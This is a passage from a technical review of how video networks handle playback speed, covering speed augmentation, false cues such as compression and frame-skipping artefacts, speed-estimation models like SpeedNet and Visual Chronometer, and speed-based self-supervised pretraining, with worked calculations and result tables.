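With very small datasets, it is unclear whether playback-speed augmentation helps or hurts. *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* (Mondal and Washington, 2026) compared ten augmentations on 75 videos of children flapping their arms, banging their heads or spinning. Used alone, interpolating extra frames gave 29.27% accuracy and random time-warping gave 24.39%, both below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/41,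 so the test set probably contained 41 clips. Mondal and Washington conclude that interpolation was the most important augmentation because leaving it out of the full set gave the highest training loss, but leaving it out also gave one of the lower validation losses.

### How much of a speed cue survives

Even when augmentation works, it only weakens the link between speed and label. To calculate by how much, suppose two classes are equally common and the natural logarithm of apparent speed is normally distributed in each, with standard deviation σ = 0.3. The means are ln 2 apart, so a typical clip of the fast class moves twice as fast as a typical clip of the slow class.

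The best rule that uses only speed puts its threshold midway between the means. A clip from the fast class falls on the wrong side if its log-speed is more than (ln 2)/2 = 0.347 below the class mean, and the slow class is the mirror image. The accuracy is therefore

Φ((ln 2)/(2σ)) = Φ(0.347/0.3) = Φ(1.155) = 87.6%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Multiplying a clip's speed by α adds ln α to its log-speed. Suppose ln α is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, so that about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.67 and 1.49. Because the program draws α independently of the clip, the variances add, and the new standard deviation is

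√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

The best rule now classifies Φ(0.347/0.5) = Φ(0.693) = 75.6% of clips correctly. Augmentation has increased the overlap between the two classes, but their mean log speeds are still ln 2 apart. A wider range of factors would increase the overlap further, but accuracy would stay above 50%. With factors drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 3.0, as in T-RECS, speed alone would still classify about 70% of the clips correctly.

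The same model shows how strongly a network should react to a change of speed. Under the best rule, doubling the playback speed raises the log-odds of the fast class by (ln 2)²/σ², which multiplies the odds by about 208 before augmentation and 6.8 afterwards. After augmentation, a network that combined speed sensibly with other cues would be much less likely to classify a slow clip played at 2× as fast, but the doubled speed would still favour the fast class and could decide a close case.

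Removing the speed cue requires every class in the training set to have the same distribution of speeds. In this example, multiplying every speed in the slow class by √2 and dividing every speed in the fast class by √2 would make the distributions coincide, so a classifier using only speed would do no better than guessing. If the distributions have different shapes, each clip can be retimed to match its percentile in a common target distribution. For example, a clip at the 30th percentile of speed in its own class would move to the 30th percentile of the target. If the classes overlap enough, unaltered clips can instead be selected so that each class has the same proportion of clips at each speed. Some work with video-language models similarly balances retimed clips across the possible answers.

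This takes more care than drawing random factors because it requires an estimate of each clip's speed, and apparent speed depends on the camera's distance and movement as well as the action. Class-specific factors can also create a new shortcut. If the slow class always loses frames and the fast class always gains repeated ones, a network can classify clips by the repeats, as ReStraV did with AI-generated video. High-frame-rate footage would avoid this, because an editor could make every version by dropping frames.

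Matching speeds across classes also doesn't guarantee steady accuracy at new speeds. Speed no longer helps predict the class, but a filter fitted to 8-pixel steps may still fail on 16-pixel ones. Random speed factors address this failure, so it could make sense to use both methods in a training set.

### When speed is part of the label

If the two classes in the calculation were walking and running, the drop from 87.6% to 75.6% would reflect a loss of useful information. Zou and colleagues warn that speed invariance could hurt performance on such pairs, although they found it useful for the broader categories in their tests.

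It remains unclear how much training on altered playback speeds hurts a model's ability to distinguish actions by their speed. HMDB51 has separate labels for walking and running, so per-class results for T-RECS's retrained models could help measure this. But apart from a few examples, Ganesh and colleagues report per-class results only for the models trained at normal speed, and a gain in average accuracy could hide a loss on these two classes.

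A narrower range of speed factors limits the damage. If runners typically move twice as fast as walkers, factors between 0.71 and 1.41 keep a typical clip of either from crossing the geometric midpoint between the two speeds. A wider range produces clips labeled "run" in which people move at walking speed. Training on these clips is reasonable if the model will meet slow-motion replays, but a poor choice if all its footage will come from a fixed security camera, where on-screen speed is a good guide to real speed.

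In robotics, a simulator can check whether a label still holds after a change of speed. *TempoVLA* (2026) retimes demonstrations of robot tasks and replays them in a simulator. At normal speed, 97.6% of the replays completed the task, compared with 92.9% at 0.75× and 92.4% at 1.25×. Even these mild changes turned about one in twenty demonstrations from a success into a failure. Video datasets have no simulator for this check, but people could watch a sample of retimed clips without the labels and name the action.

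*TempoVLA* also suggests an alternative to invariance, because it gives the controller the intended speed as an input. An action classifier could also receive the playback speed as an input. Given the playback speed, frame rate and stride, it could in principle convert displacement between frames into movement per second of the event. It could then correct for slow motion and still distinguish a run from a walk. Frame Flexible Network's separate normalisation layers do something similar for the frame count. However, public videos often lack reliable playback-speed metadata, so the classifier would need an estimate, and errors in that estimate could bring the shortcut back.

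### Motion shape or static appearance

A network that relies less on speed has to rely more on something else. It might learn the shape of the motion, such as the order of poses in a jump and the path of the legs, or it might rely on the background, such as the sandpit and the running track. The spread in the T-RECS table cannot show which.

Random skipping helped more with diving and throwing than with playing instruments, which weakly suggests that the gains came from better use of motion. But a classifier that stopped using misleading motion and relied instead on objects such as the diving board would also improve in these classes.

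T-RECS's slow playback factors may teach a network to rely on static appearance. When C3D classifies an action from about four neighbouring frames, the scene is often the only useful cue. The sinusoidal schedule probably produces such clips about one time in six. ALBAR discourages reliance on static appearance by penalising a network for recognising frozen clips. A minimum factor of 0.5 would reduce the problem, as would taking slow clips from high-speed recordings, although those clips would still cover only a short part of the action.

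*Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, 2022) presents videos in which no single frame contains anything recognisable, but a person appears when the video plays. To make them, a program estimates how each part of a real video moves and then shifts an image of random noise along the same paths. People recognised the actions in these videos about as well as in the originals, and much better than the 11 networks tested.

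Participants in the earlier human tests practised on the noise videos first, whereas *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) tests people and networks that have learned only from ordinary footage. The newer design is better for studying speed augmentation, because practice on noise videos would itself teach a network to use motion. Researchers could train one network on ordinary clips and another on the same clips at random speeds, then test both on noise videos at several playback speeds. The second network should do better and lose less accuracy at unfamiliar speeds if augmentation taught it motion shape, but do worse if augmentation made it rely more on the scene.

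*Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) measures the balance between static and dynamic information inside the network. It finds that most models favour static information and that most reach their final balance in the first half of training. If that also holds for speed augmentation, adding altered clips only at the end may change little. No study yet seems to have applied this measurement to speed-augmented models.

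### Networks that read several rates

A designer can also build a network that processes each clip at more than one frame rate, instead of altering the training clips. SlowFast has a slow branch that takes widely spaced frames and a fast branch that takes closely spaced frames from the same stretch of video. The two branches exchange features partway through. A quick hand movement that falls between two frames of the slow branch can still appear in the fast one.

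Yang and colleagues' Temporal Pyramid Network processes the video only once. Its later layers already combine information over longer stretches of time than its earlier ones. The network takes features from two depths, reduces them to different temporal rates and passes information between them before making its prediction.

Zhu and colleagues compared both designs on Kinetics-400. The versions here have 50 layers, and the first row is SlowFast's slow branch on its own:

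| Network | Accuracy | Operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow branch, 8 frames | 74.41% | 41.9 billion | 32.5 million |
| SlowFast, 8 slow and 32 fast frames | 76.66% | 50.6 billion | 34.6 million |
| Temporal Pyramid Network, 8 frames | 77.04% | 50.5 billion | 71.8 million |

Both designs beat the single branch by two to three points, even though that branch had the advantage of starting from a network trained on still images. The pyramid is slightly more accurate than SlowFast for the same computation, but it has twice as many parameters.

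Yang and colleagues also tested whether the pyramid helps with tempo in particular. They used a separate classifier to give each frame of a video a probability for the correct action, then measured how long that probability stayed above half its peak. A long stretch counted as a slow tempo. Tempo varied most in the somersaulting class and least in shearing sheep. When they sorted the Kinetics-400 classes by this variation and averaged the pyramid's gains in groups of ten, classes with more varied tempo tended to gain more.

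The trend supports their explanation, but the measure is indirect. The probability may stay high because the action is slow, because the person repeats it, or because an object that identifies the action remains in view. Classes with varied clips may also be harder to recognise, which leaves more room for improvement. Averaging in groups of ten hides how much individual classes depart from the trend.

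In a second test, which changed the speed directly, Yang and colleagues trained a network at a stride of 8 and tested it at strides from 2 to 16. With the pyramid, accuracy changed less as the stride moved away from 8. Liu, Yuan and Tu (2022), in *Motion-driven Visual Tempo Learning for Video-based Action Recognition*, found a similar benefit on Something-Something V1 with a module that compares each frame with both its neighbour and a distant frame. They trained their network at a stride of 4 and tested it at strides from 2 to 8. When a video was too short for the longer strides, they repeated its last frame, so some of the drop in accuracy at those strides comes from missing movement.

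Some of the improvement from these modules comes from better use of motion. Adding the pyramid to TSN, which otherwise pools predictions from separate frames, raised accuracy on Something-Something V1 from 19.7% to 40.6%. TSM, which already passes information between frames, improved only from 45.6% to 49.0%. On EPIC-Kitchens, the pyramid raised TSN's accuracy by 12.9 points for verbs and 1.6 for nouns. These uneven gains suggest that TSN mainly lacked a way to connect its frames at any tempo.

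*GERD* (2024) tests a design meant to handle changes in speed without training on them. The design copies a network into five channels whose time constants differ by factors of 2, so a movement at twice the speed should produce a similar response in the adjacent channel. After training at a single speed on simulated event-camera data, the network located moving objects at eight unseen speeds much more accurately than a one-channel version. Both versions were still most accurate at the training speed.

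None of these designs breaks the link between speed and label in the training data. Comparing a clip at two rates may make its speed easier to measure, which helps a network tell walking from running but also helps it use slow motion as a cue for the high jump. If such a network were trained on classes with matched speeds, that cue would no longer help it predict the training labels, but it would still be able to follow fast and slow movement.

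## Networks trained to recognise playback speed, and the false cues they find

Speed augmentation trains a network to give the same label at every playback speed. Some researchers instead train networks to recognise the speed. This needs no human labels, because a program that speeds up a video by dropping frames can label it with the speed it used. But dropping frames changes more than the motion in a clip, and a network can learn to detect those other changes rather than the speed of the motion.

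### A task with no perfect score

Benaim and colleagues trained SpeedNet to tell whether a clip plays at normal speed or about twice as fast. For a video that runs at L frames per second, an input of L frames covers one second of the event at normal speed and about two seconds when sped up. They trained the network on the 246,000 videos in Kinetics, without using the action labels.

Some of these clips have no recognisable answer. A slow walk played at 2× looks like an ordinary brisk walk, and an empty room looks the same at any speed. Benaim and colleagues therefore neither expected nor wanted perfect accuracy. If a share u of the clips is undecidable, a network that guesses on those and gets all the others right will score

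1 − u/2

A score of 97% would mean at most 6% of clips are undecidable, which is hard to believe of a collection with so many slow or nearly still activities. A score that high suggests the network has found a cue people can't see. *ASCNet* (2021) cites the same ambiguity as a reason not to predict speed directly, and instead trains a network to produce similar features for two clips that share a playback speed.

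### SpeedNet's three safeguards

The first safeguard is to resize each training clip at random to between 64 and 336 pixels across. This blurs the faint flicker left by compression. It also makes displacement a poor guide to speed. A movement of 8 pixels in a 224-pixel picture becomes 2.3 pixels at the smallest size and 12 at the largest. Resizing can therefore change the apparent speed by a factor of more than 5, while the two classes differ by a factor of about 2.

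The second safeguard varies how many frames the program skips. The program takes a run of frames three times as long as the network needs and draws a factor f, between 1 and 1.2 for a normal clip or between 1.7 and 2.2 for a fast one. It then drops each frame with probability 1 − 1/f and keeps a run of the remaining frames. At f = 2, this removes about half the frames at random instead of every second one, so fast clips have no fixed pattern of gaps.

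Random dropping could itself create a false cue. Normal clips lose at most about 17% of their frames, while fast ones lose 41% to 55%, so the fast clips are much jerkier. But the test clips had evenly spaced frames, so jerkiness would not have helped a network recognise their speed.

The third safeguard was to include both the normal and the fast version of each clip in the same batch, the small group of clips a network processes before each adjustment of its weights. The two classes within a batch then show the same scenes, cameras and lighting, so the network cannot use these to tell them apart. Benaim and colleagues found that this made the network much less reliant on artificial cues. It is less clear why it should help against compression traces, which can differ between the two versions of a clip.

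### Accuracy with and without the safeguards

To find out what the network had learned, Benaim and colleagues tested it on Kinetics and on Need for Speed, a set of 100 videos filmed at 240 frames per second. They took every tenth frame of a Need for Speed video for the normal-speed version (24 fps) and every twentieth for the fast version (12 fps). The last row of the table shows the results for a small network that received only the average optical flow in each frame (the estimated size of the movement in pixels).

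| Training | Kinetics | Need for Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 75.6% | 73.6% |
| Varied skipping and resizing | 88.2% | 59.3% |
| Resizing only | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| No safeguards | 96.9% | 57.4% |
| Average optical flow only | 55.8% | 55.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Without safeguards against false cues, the network looks nearly perfect on Kinetics but is hardly better than the optical-flow baseline on Need for Speed.

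Much of this probably comes from how the two test sets were made. In Kinetics, the normal clips use consecutive frames and only the fast versions skip any. A network can therefore do well by detecting whether two frames were consecutive in the original file. In Need for Speed, both versions skip frames, which removes this cue.

The fall from 96.9% to 57.4% wouldn't prove this by itself. Need for Speed differs from Kinetics in its subjects, cameras and motion blur, and a network might do badly there simply because the footage is unfamiliar. The first row is better evidence, because with all three safeguards accuracy fell by 21.3 points on Kinetics but rose by 16.2 on Need for Speed. If unfamiliar footage had been the whole problem, changing how the Kinetics clips were prepared should not have raised accuracy on Need for Speed so much.

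Most of the improvement came from putting both versions of each clip in the same batch. Resizing and varied skipping together lowered accuracy on Kinetics by 8.7 points and raised it on Need for Speed by only 1.9. They made the false cues harder to use but taught the network little about natural motion. Pairing the versions then added 14.3 points on Need for Speed. Benaim and colleagues did not list a run with pairing alone, so resizing and varied skipping may matter more in combination with pairing than these results suggest.

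The remaining two-point gap between the datasets is too small to interpret, because clips from the same 100 videos resemble one another and another 100 videos could easily give a different score.

### Which false cues?

The table shows that SpeedNet used something peculiar to the Kinetics clips, but it can't separate compression from the other effects of skipping frames.

Compression can reveal a change of speed. Hosler and Stamm trained a classifier that uses only the number of bytes in each encoded frame. Tested on one playback speed at a time, it was 94.1% to 99.1% accurate on slowed videos and 83.1% to 94.6% on sped-up ones. However, these traces appear when an editor saves the altered video again, whereas SpeedNet's training program dropped frames from videos it had already decoded.

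The original compression could still reveal that frames were skipped. In the coding order that Hosler and Stamm describe, an encoder stores frame 0 and then frame 4, fills in frame 2 using both, and adds frames 1 and 3 last. If it stores the frames it adds later less precisely, picture quality rises and falls in a cycle of four frames. Keeping every second frame removes frames 1 and 3 and shortens the cycle to two. A network could identify fast clips by detecting this shorter cycle, without detecting any motion.

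Earlier work on a related task found a false cue in an unexpected place, the black borders around videos. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. It was right 98% of the time on UCF101. Almost half of the videos had borders that compression had left not quite black, in a pattern that differed between forward and backward playback. When the team made the borders completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

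The network also used camera operators' habits as a cue. In some of the clips it classified most confidently, the camera tilted down or zoomed in on the subject. On videos that could be stabilised well, removing camera movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

Wei and colleagues then tested the effect of compression on videos whose frames had been stored independently. They encoded copies in H.264, in forward and in reverse order, and trained and tested on every combination. Accuracy stayed between 58.1% and 59.1%, so the encoding made no noticeable difference once the borders and camera movement had been removed. This result does not rule out compression as a cue for SpeedNet, which received the pixels. Wei and colleagues' network received only optical flow, which hides most pixel flicker.

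Their remedy of removing borders and keeping only clips that could be stabilised also shrank the dataset, from about 266,000 Kinetics videos to 58,000.

Jenni, Woodson and Caba Heilbron (2022), in *Video-ReTime*, found signs of the same problem in a network that estimates speed between each pair of frames, so it can follow speed changes within a clip. Adding the difference between neighbouring frames as an input raised its accuracy at naming the speed from 84.1% to 85.5%, but made its features less useful for recognising actions. Jenni and colleagues suspect that the differences made the network more sensitive to camera motion and encoding artefacts. This is plausible, because subtracting one frame from the next removes the still parts of the picture and leaves the flicker. Taking differences between the network's later features instead made the features more useful for recognising actions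 and hardly changed speed accuracy.

A comparison model in the same paper, trained on clips with one speed throughout, chose correctly among 1×, 2× and 4× in 87.0% of Kinetics clips. SpeedNet scored 75.6% with only two choices. A 4× clip is easier to spot, and the comparison model received twice as many frames, which may legitimately explain its higher score. But both training and testing used Kinetics, where only the faster classes skip frames, so the model may also have relied on artifacts of frame skipping. A test on high-speed recordings would show how much of the accuracy remains without that cue.

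Slowing a clip by repeating frames creates an even simpler cue, because two identical frames in a row are enough to show that the clip is slow. Wang, Jiao and Liu (2020) repeated frames in one version of their task in *Self-supervised Video Representation Learning by Pace Prediction*, with speeds from 1/3× to 3×. *TransRank* (2022) warns against any task that a network can solve from a small part of a clip. In its experiments, shuffled frames and clips that run forwards and then backwards were much easier to recognise, and adding them to training made the network worse at later tasks.

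A speed task can be designed to avoid some of these cues. In TransRank, even the 1× clips take every second frame, so no class contains consecutive frames and a network can't succeed just by recognising them. Wang and colleagues instead changed the colours of each frame separately, which makes tiny differences in brightness between frames unreliable and stops repeated frames from matching exactly. On a version of the task with speeds from 1× to 4×, this raised later action-recognition accuracy from 72.0% to 73.9%, and it worked much better than applying one colour change to the whole clip.

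### Speediness and the size of the motion

With the false cues mostly blocked, SpeedNet could still have relied on displacement. The optical-flow baseline shows how little this would have achieved. The formula used earlier for two action classes also applies here. If the logarithm of apparent speed is normally distributed across clips with standard deviation σ, doubling the playback speed moves it by ln 2, and the best rule based on apparent speed alone scores

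Φ((ln 2)/(2σ))

With σ = 1, clips one standard deviation apart differ in apparent speed by a factor of 2.7, and the rule scores 63.6%. For the rule to score only the baseline's 55.8%, σ would have to be about 2.4, or a factor of 11. Either Kinetics clips vary that much, or the baseline network made poor use of the flow. In both cases, an ordinary difference in camera distance can easily change apparent speed more than doubling the playback speed does.

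SpeedNet did much better on the walker who approaches the camera. Its output stayed close to "normal" throughout the original video. At 2×, it classified the walking as too fast and the stretches without a person as normal. Maps of the regions behind its decisions mostly highlighted the main moving figure, even when the camera was also moving. For someone doing a flip, the highlighted area included the leg.

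SpeedNet can also estimate other speeds, although it was trained on only two classes. The method is to play a video at 1×, 1.25×, 1.56× and higher speeds, up to about 9×, and find the highest speed at which SpeedNet still classifies the motion as normal. If a clip looks normal at 4×, it was probably in slow motion. This lets an editor speed up the slow parts of a video more than the fast ones. Benaim and colleagues also used the network's features for action recognition, with some success.

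SpeedNet tends to fail when the camera moves violently or when something moves very fast or close to the lens. In one gymnastics video, it classified a normal-speed stretch with large camera and body movements as sped up. Benaim and colleagues suggest that Kinetics has too few normal-speed clips with such large displacements, which usually appear in 2× clips. For these clips, SpeedNet seems to rely on the size of the motion, which it was supposed to avoid doing. Performance also depends on the architecture. When the team replaced SpeedNet's base network with I3D, accuracy at recognising sped-up clips dropped to 63.1%.

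### Estimating the physical frame rate

Gao and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with an estimate of a clip's physical frame rate, the number of frames per second of real-world time. Their network, Visual Chronometer, predicts the logarithm of the rate, so training penalises mistaking 20 fps for 40 as much as mistaking 30 for 60.

The training videos came from sources with reliable frame rates, such as high-speed recordings and cameras synchronised with other sensors on cars. Gao and colleagues first used an interpolation network to bring every video up to 240 fps. They then made slower versions with different amounts of motion blur, including none, or with a simulated rolling shutter. A camera with a rolling shutter reads its sensor line by line, so a fast-moving upright pole appears to lean. They simulated this effect by taking each column of the picture from a slightly later moment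 than the one before.

No source supplied both training and test clips, which prevents the network from scoring well by recognising a camera or collection whose frame rate it has learned. On 4,000 test clips, the version trained for common rates, from 12 to 60 fps, gave estimates that were off by 3.46 fps on average, or 9%. The version trained for rates from 2 to 240 fps was off by 7.76 fps, or 21%.

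The simulated camera effects, which the team considered critical, account for part of this accuracy. Training on plain frame skipping gave an average error of 5.12 fps. Adding blur reduced it to 4.87, and adding the rolling shutter reduced it to 3.46. But the test clips come from the same dataset and probably went through the same processing, so the effects may help partly by making the training clips resemble the test clips.

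The split by source does not remove one possible false cue, the marks left by interpolation. Interpolating a 30 fps recording to 240 fps means inventing seven of every eight frames. A 120 fps clip made from the result would consist mostly of invented frames, while a sharp 15 fps clip could consist entirely of real ones. A network that detected the marks of interpolation could therefore use them to estimate the frame rate, even on new sources. Testing on high-speed footage whose frame rate was changed only by dropping frames, as Benaim and colleagues did, would rule this out.

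Gao and colleagues also compared their network with video-language models, but the comparison looks unreliable. The test clips average 38.8 fps, yet in 11 of the 12 results for these models, the average error is exactly 50 minus the average prediction. One would expect this if the team had scored those models only on 50 fps clips.

When tested on AI-generated video, Visual Chronometer estimated a physical frame rate higher than the file's own rate for all 17 generator configurations, which would mean that the videos play in slow motion. For example, Sora 2's files run at 30 fps, and the average estimate was 36.2 fps.

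A network with low confidence on unfamiliar footage could produce a similar result by predicting values near the middle of its training range, since most of the generated files run at 24 fps. A study with people gives better support, because in 1,490 comparisons between versions of the same video, participants preferred those replayed at the estimated rate to the originals. The estimated preference shares were 44.2% for one correction applied to the whole video, 36.9% for corrections that varied within it, and 19.0% for the original. This supports the direction of the correction more than its exact size, because the study did not include a version sped up by a fixed amount.

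### Learning speed changes from sound

Wu and colleagues looked for training labels in the soundtrack. Speeding up a recording raises its pitch and slowing it down lowers it, so a program can find when a video changes speed by looking for a sudden shift in pitch. This works only if nobody has replaced the original sound with music.

This gave the team more than 8,000 labels, which they used to train a video transformer. The transformer receives only the pictures, so it also works on silent footage. For the test, four people relabelled the clips, and the team kept those where the human labels matched the labels from the sound. Each clip lasted two seconds, and the network had to predict whether the speed changed in the middle third.

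It was right for 92.4% of clips. A rule based on sudden changes in the amount of optical flow scored 80.4%, and Google's video-language model Gemini 2.5 scored 59.5%. All three may do worse on gradual or unclear changes, because the team removed clips where people's judgements didn't match the sound.

Optical flow does surprisingly well here, given how badly it did in Benaim and colleagues' test, because the scene serves as its own reference. When a video slows down partway through a shot, the distance to the camera usually stays about the same, so a sudden drop in displacement is evidence that playback slowed. Comparisons across different videos lack that reference.

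Labels from sound avoid dropping frames artificially, but they don't remove every false cue. Editors often slow a video by repeating frames, and a detector could learn to detect the repeats. Testing it on speed changes made only from high-speed recordings would show how much it relies on them.

### Why the loss leaves the scale open

Knowing when the speed changes does not tell a network what the speed is. For this, Wu and colleagues used a rule that any correct estimator must obey. If V is a clip and Vᵏ is the same clip played k times faster, the estimate for Vᵏ should be k times the estimate for V. An estimator f that obeys this rule is speed-equivariant. The training loss measures how far it is from doing so:

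L = [log f(Vᵏ) − log(k·f(V))]²

Computing this loss doesn't require knowing the true speed of V. If the network estimates 0.5 for a clip and 1.5 for the version played three times faster, the loss is zero. It is also zero if the estimates are 5 and 15. More generally, suppose that f always returns c times the true speed x. Then

log(c·k·x) − log(k·c·x) = 0

for every positive c, so the loss cannot tell the network which scale is right.

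The scale c can be wrong, and it can also differ from video to video, because the loss only requires c to stay the same when a given video is sped up. A network that output the average displacement in pixels would have almost no loss, since doubling the playback speed doubles the distance that a steadily moving object travels between frames. Yet its output would differ for two people walking at the same pace at different distances from the camera, so the loss does not separate speediness from the size of the motion.

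The loss does rule out some other cues. A network might learn that bursting balloons usually appear in extreme slow motion and give every balloon video the same low estimate. That estimate would not change with k, so the loss would be (log k)², which is large for large k. Relying on motion blur would fail in the same way, because dropping frames leaves the blur in the remaining frames unchanged. A network could still use the subject or the blur to choose c.

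To set the scale, Wu and colleagues added a small set of videos with known playback speeds, including high-speed recordings, and trained the network to predict those speeds directly. The network can learn to correct for camera distance or the type of event only from these examples or from its earlier training.

The network's first estimates were still inaccurate for extremely slow videos, in which hardly anything moves between frames, so the team applied the network three times. For example, if a video plays at 1/16× and the first estimate is 1/8×, the program speeds it up eightfold to 1/2×, which is closer to the speeds common in training. If the network then correctly estimates 1/2×, multiplying the two estimates gives 1/16×.

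### Comparison with people

Wu and colleagues tested the estimates on 111 online videos whose titles or descriptions gave the playback speed. They also asked people experienced at the task to adjust a slider until the motion looked natural, which took about 40 seconds per video. The correlations in the table use the logarithm of speed. The last column gives the root mean squared error as a factor, so 2 means a typical estimate is half or double the true speed.

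| Method | Correlation with true speed | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.880 | 1.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| Visual Chronometer | 0.508 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.426 | 4.80 |
| Average optical flow | 0.385 | not applicable |

With 111 videos, the 95% confidence interval for the network's correlation runs from about 0.64 to 0.81, so its gaps to people and to Visual Chronometer are both unlikely to be due to chance. People were also far from exact. An error of a factor of 1.64 means they might judge a quarter-speed video to be playing at about 0.15× or 0.41×. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the videos themselves.

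Repeating the estimate made the network much more accurate. Without it, the correlation was 0.680 and the typical error factor was 2.5. Training on a wide range of speeds also helped. A network trained on ordinary footage and a set of 240 fps recordings had a correlation of just 0.632, even with repeated estimates.

Wu and colleagues point out that Visual Chronometer's training videos mostly run at 60 fps or less, with only 8 at 120 fps and 118 at 240 fps. They argue that it therefore covers a narrow range of speeds and is often inaccurate. Its low score in their test supports the claim of inaccuracy, but the narrow training range alone could explain much of that score. A 30 fps file that plays at 1/100× has a physical frame rate of 3,000 fps. Visual Chronometer's wide version trained on rates up to 240 fps, and its common version on rates up to 60 fps, which is half speed for a 30 fps file.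 Neither trained on extreme slow motion, so a poor result there is weak evidence of how either works on ordinary video. The 9% error in Gao and colleagues' test also cannot be compared with a factor of 1.91 on videos that cover a much wider range.

Wu and colleagues used their estimator to label SloMo-44K, a set of 44,632 slow-motion clips, and then trained a video generator to produce motion at a chosen speed. The generator divides speeds between 0.01× and 1× into ten steps, each a factor of about 1.58. If the labels are as inaccurate as the estimates in the test, a typical label is off by more than a step. Random errors would only make the steps less distinct, but a false cue used by the estimator would bias the labels. For example, if the estimator consistently judged close-up videos to be faster than they are, the generator would learn the same error.

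The team reports that the estimator can fail when a video contains little motion or when people deliberately move slowly. Someone imitating slow motion can make a clip played at normal speed look as if it runs at half speed. An estimate of 0.5× would be wrong as a playback speed but reasonable as a judgement of speediness, because the person is moving more slowly than is natural. Only motion the performer does not control, such as the fall of a dropped object or the swing of loose hair, would show that the footage had not been slowed.

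## What speed-based pretraining leaves in the features

Many researchers who train a network to recognise playback speed want the features it learns and have little use for its speed estimates. For them, speed recognition is a pretext task, a training task whose answers come from the data itself. They then add a new last layer and train on labelled clips to recognise actions. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer in this second stage, while a linear probe trains only the new layer, a simple classifier, and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

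If the action classifier improves, the pretext task taught the network something useful, which could be sensitivity to speed or better features for poses or objects.

### Preserving, discarding or isolating speed

Suppose a network turns a clip into a list of features, z. What happens to speed in z depends on the task:

- Predicting each clip's speed preserves it, because a classifier must be able to read the speed from z.
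- Treating a 1× clip and a 2× clip of the same video as a match discards it, because z has to be similar for both.
- Matching clips of different videos that play at the same speed isolates it, because the clips reliably share nothing else.

Wang and colleagues compared all three tasks on one network, R(2+1)D, which splits 3D filters into spatial and temporal parts. The clips ran at 1× to 4×. If the network gives the true speed a probability p, the prediction loss is

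L_cls = −log p

For matching, they used a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of matching clips together and pushes those of other clips apart:

L_ctr = −log [exp(z·z⁺) / (exp(z·z⁺) + Σ exp(z·z⁻))]

Here z⁺ belongs to a matching clip and each z⁻ to a non-matching one. The combined loss is L_cls + 0.1·L_ctr. The team pretrained the network on UCF101 without labels, then fine-tuned it on labelled clips:

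| Pretraining | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-speed matching | 59.4% | 20.3% |
| Same-video matching | 67.3% | 28.6% |
| Speed prediction | 73.9% | 33.8% |
| Speed prediction and same-speed matching | 73.6% | 32.3% |
| Speed prediction and same-video matching | 75.8% | 35.0% |

Without pretraining, the network scored 56.0% on UCF101. Preserving speed worked better than discarding it, but speed prediction and same-speed matching differ by 14.5 points on UCF101 despite using the same labels, so the information a task requires does not fully determine how useful the features become. Wang and colleagues suspect that four speeds leave too few non-matching clips in each batch. But if the speeds are equally common, about three quarters of the clips still don't match, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

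The best combination joins speed classification, which needs speed information in z, with matching clips across speeds, which favors ignoring it. Both tasks can succeed if different parts of z carry content and speed. In a further version, an extra layer between z and the contrastive loss raised accuracy to 75.9% on UCF101 and 35.9% on HMDB51. Suppose z has two numbers for content and one for speed. The extra layer can ignore the speed number, so clips of one video match at every speed, while the speed classifier still uses it. Matching across speeds therefore removes speed information only from the layer where the loss applies. A linear probe for speed would show how much remains in z.

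### Reconstructing a slower clip

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Video Playback Rate Perception for Self-supervised Spatio-Temporal Representation Learning*, paired speed prediction with reconstruction. Their network receives a clip made by skipping frames, names its speed and generates a slower version of it. The loss is

L = 0.1·L_cls + (1/N) Σ m(y − g)²

where y is a generated pixel value, g is the true one and N is the number of pixels. The weight m runs from 0.8 to 2 and is larger where neighbouring frames differ more, so errors in moving regions cost more.

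Reconstructing the missing frames should require detailed knowledge of short movements. Accuracy on UCF101 was 62.0% without pretraining, 69.9% with speed prediction alone, up to 68.4% with reconstruction alone, and 70.9% with both.

But a control in the same experiment suggests that slowing the clip down contributed almost nothing. Accuracy was 68.1% when the network only had to reproduce the clip at its input speed, 68.2% when it had to slow the clip by a factor of two, and 68.4% by a factor of four. The motion weighting mattered more, since plain reproduction without it gave 67.1%.

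### Matching speeds across videos

*ASCNet* matches clips without pushing any others apart. Its network has one output for appearance, a, and another for speed, m. The loss is

L = ½|a′ᵢ − aⱼ|² + ½|m′ᵢ − mₖ|²

Clips i and j come from the same video, possibly at different speeds, while clip k comes from another video at the same speed as i. A slowly updated copy of the network produces the outputs without a prime, and an extra layer predicts those outputs from clip i.

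With a 3D ResNet-18, accuracy on UCF101 was 42.40% without pretraining, 43.40% with the speed term alone, 64.76% with the appearance term alone and 70.71% with both. The speed term added only one point by itself but about six when combined with the appearance term. It may do little alone because it doesn't require different outputs for clips with different speeds, so a network can satisfy it by giving almost the same output for every clip. The appearance term may prevent this by keeping the features varied.

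Replacing the speed term with ordinary speed prediction gave 68.93%, so most of the six points did not depend on matching. The 70.71% came from choosing clip k among videos that looked similar to clip i, while choosing it from any other video gave 69.55%. Similar-looking videos share objects and scenes as well as speed, so the extra point may come from the objects and scenes rather than from speed.

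### Transfer from matched baselines

Accuracy after pretraining means little without the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch under the same conditions. These are the UCF101 results after fine-tuning:

| Source | Network | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benaim and colleagues | S3D-G | 73.8% | 81.1% | 7.3 |
| Benaim and colleagues | I3D | 47.9% | 66.7% | 18.8 |
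| Yao and colleagues | C3D | 61.8% | 69.1% | 7.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | R(2+1)D | 55.8% | 72.1% | 16.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | R(2+1)D | 56.0% | 75.9% | 19.9 |
| *ASCNet* | R(2+1)D | 56.0% | 76.0% | 20.0 |
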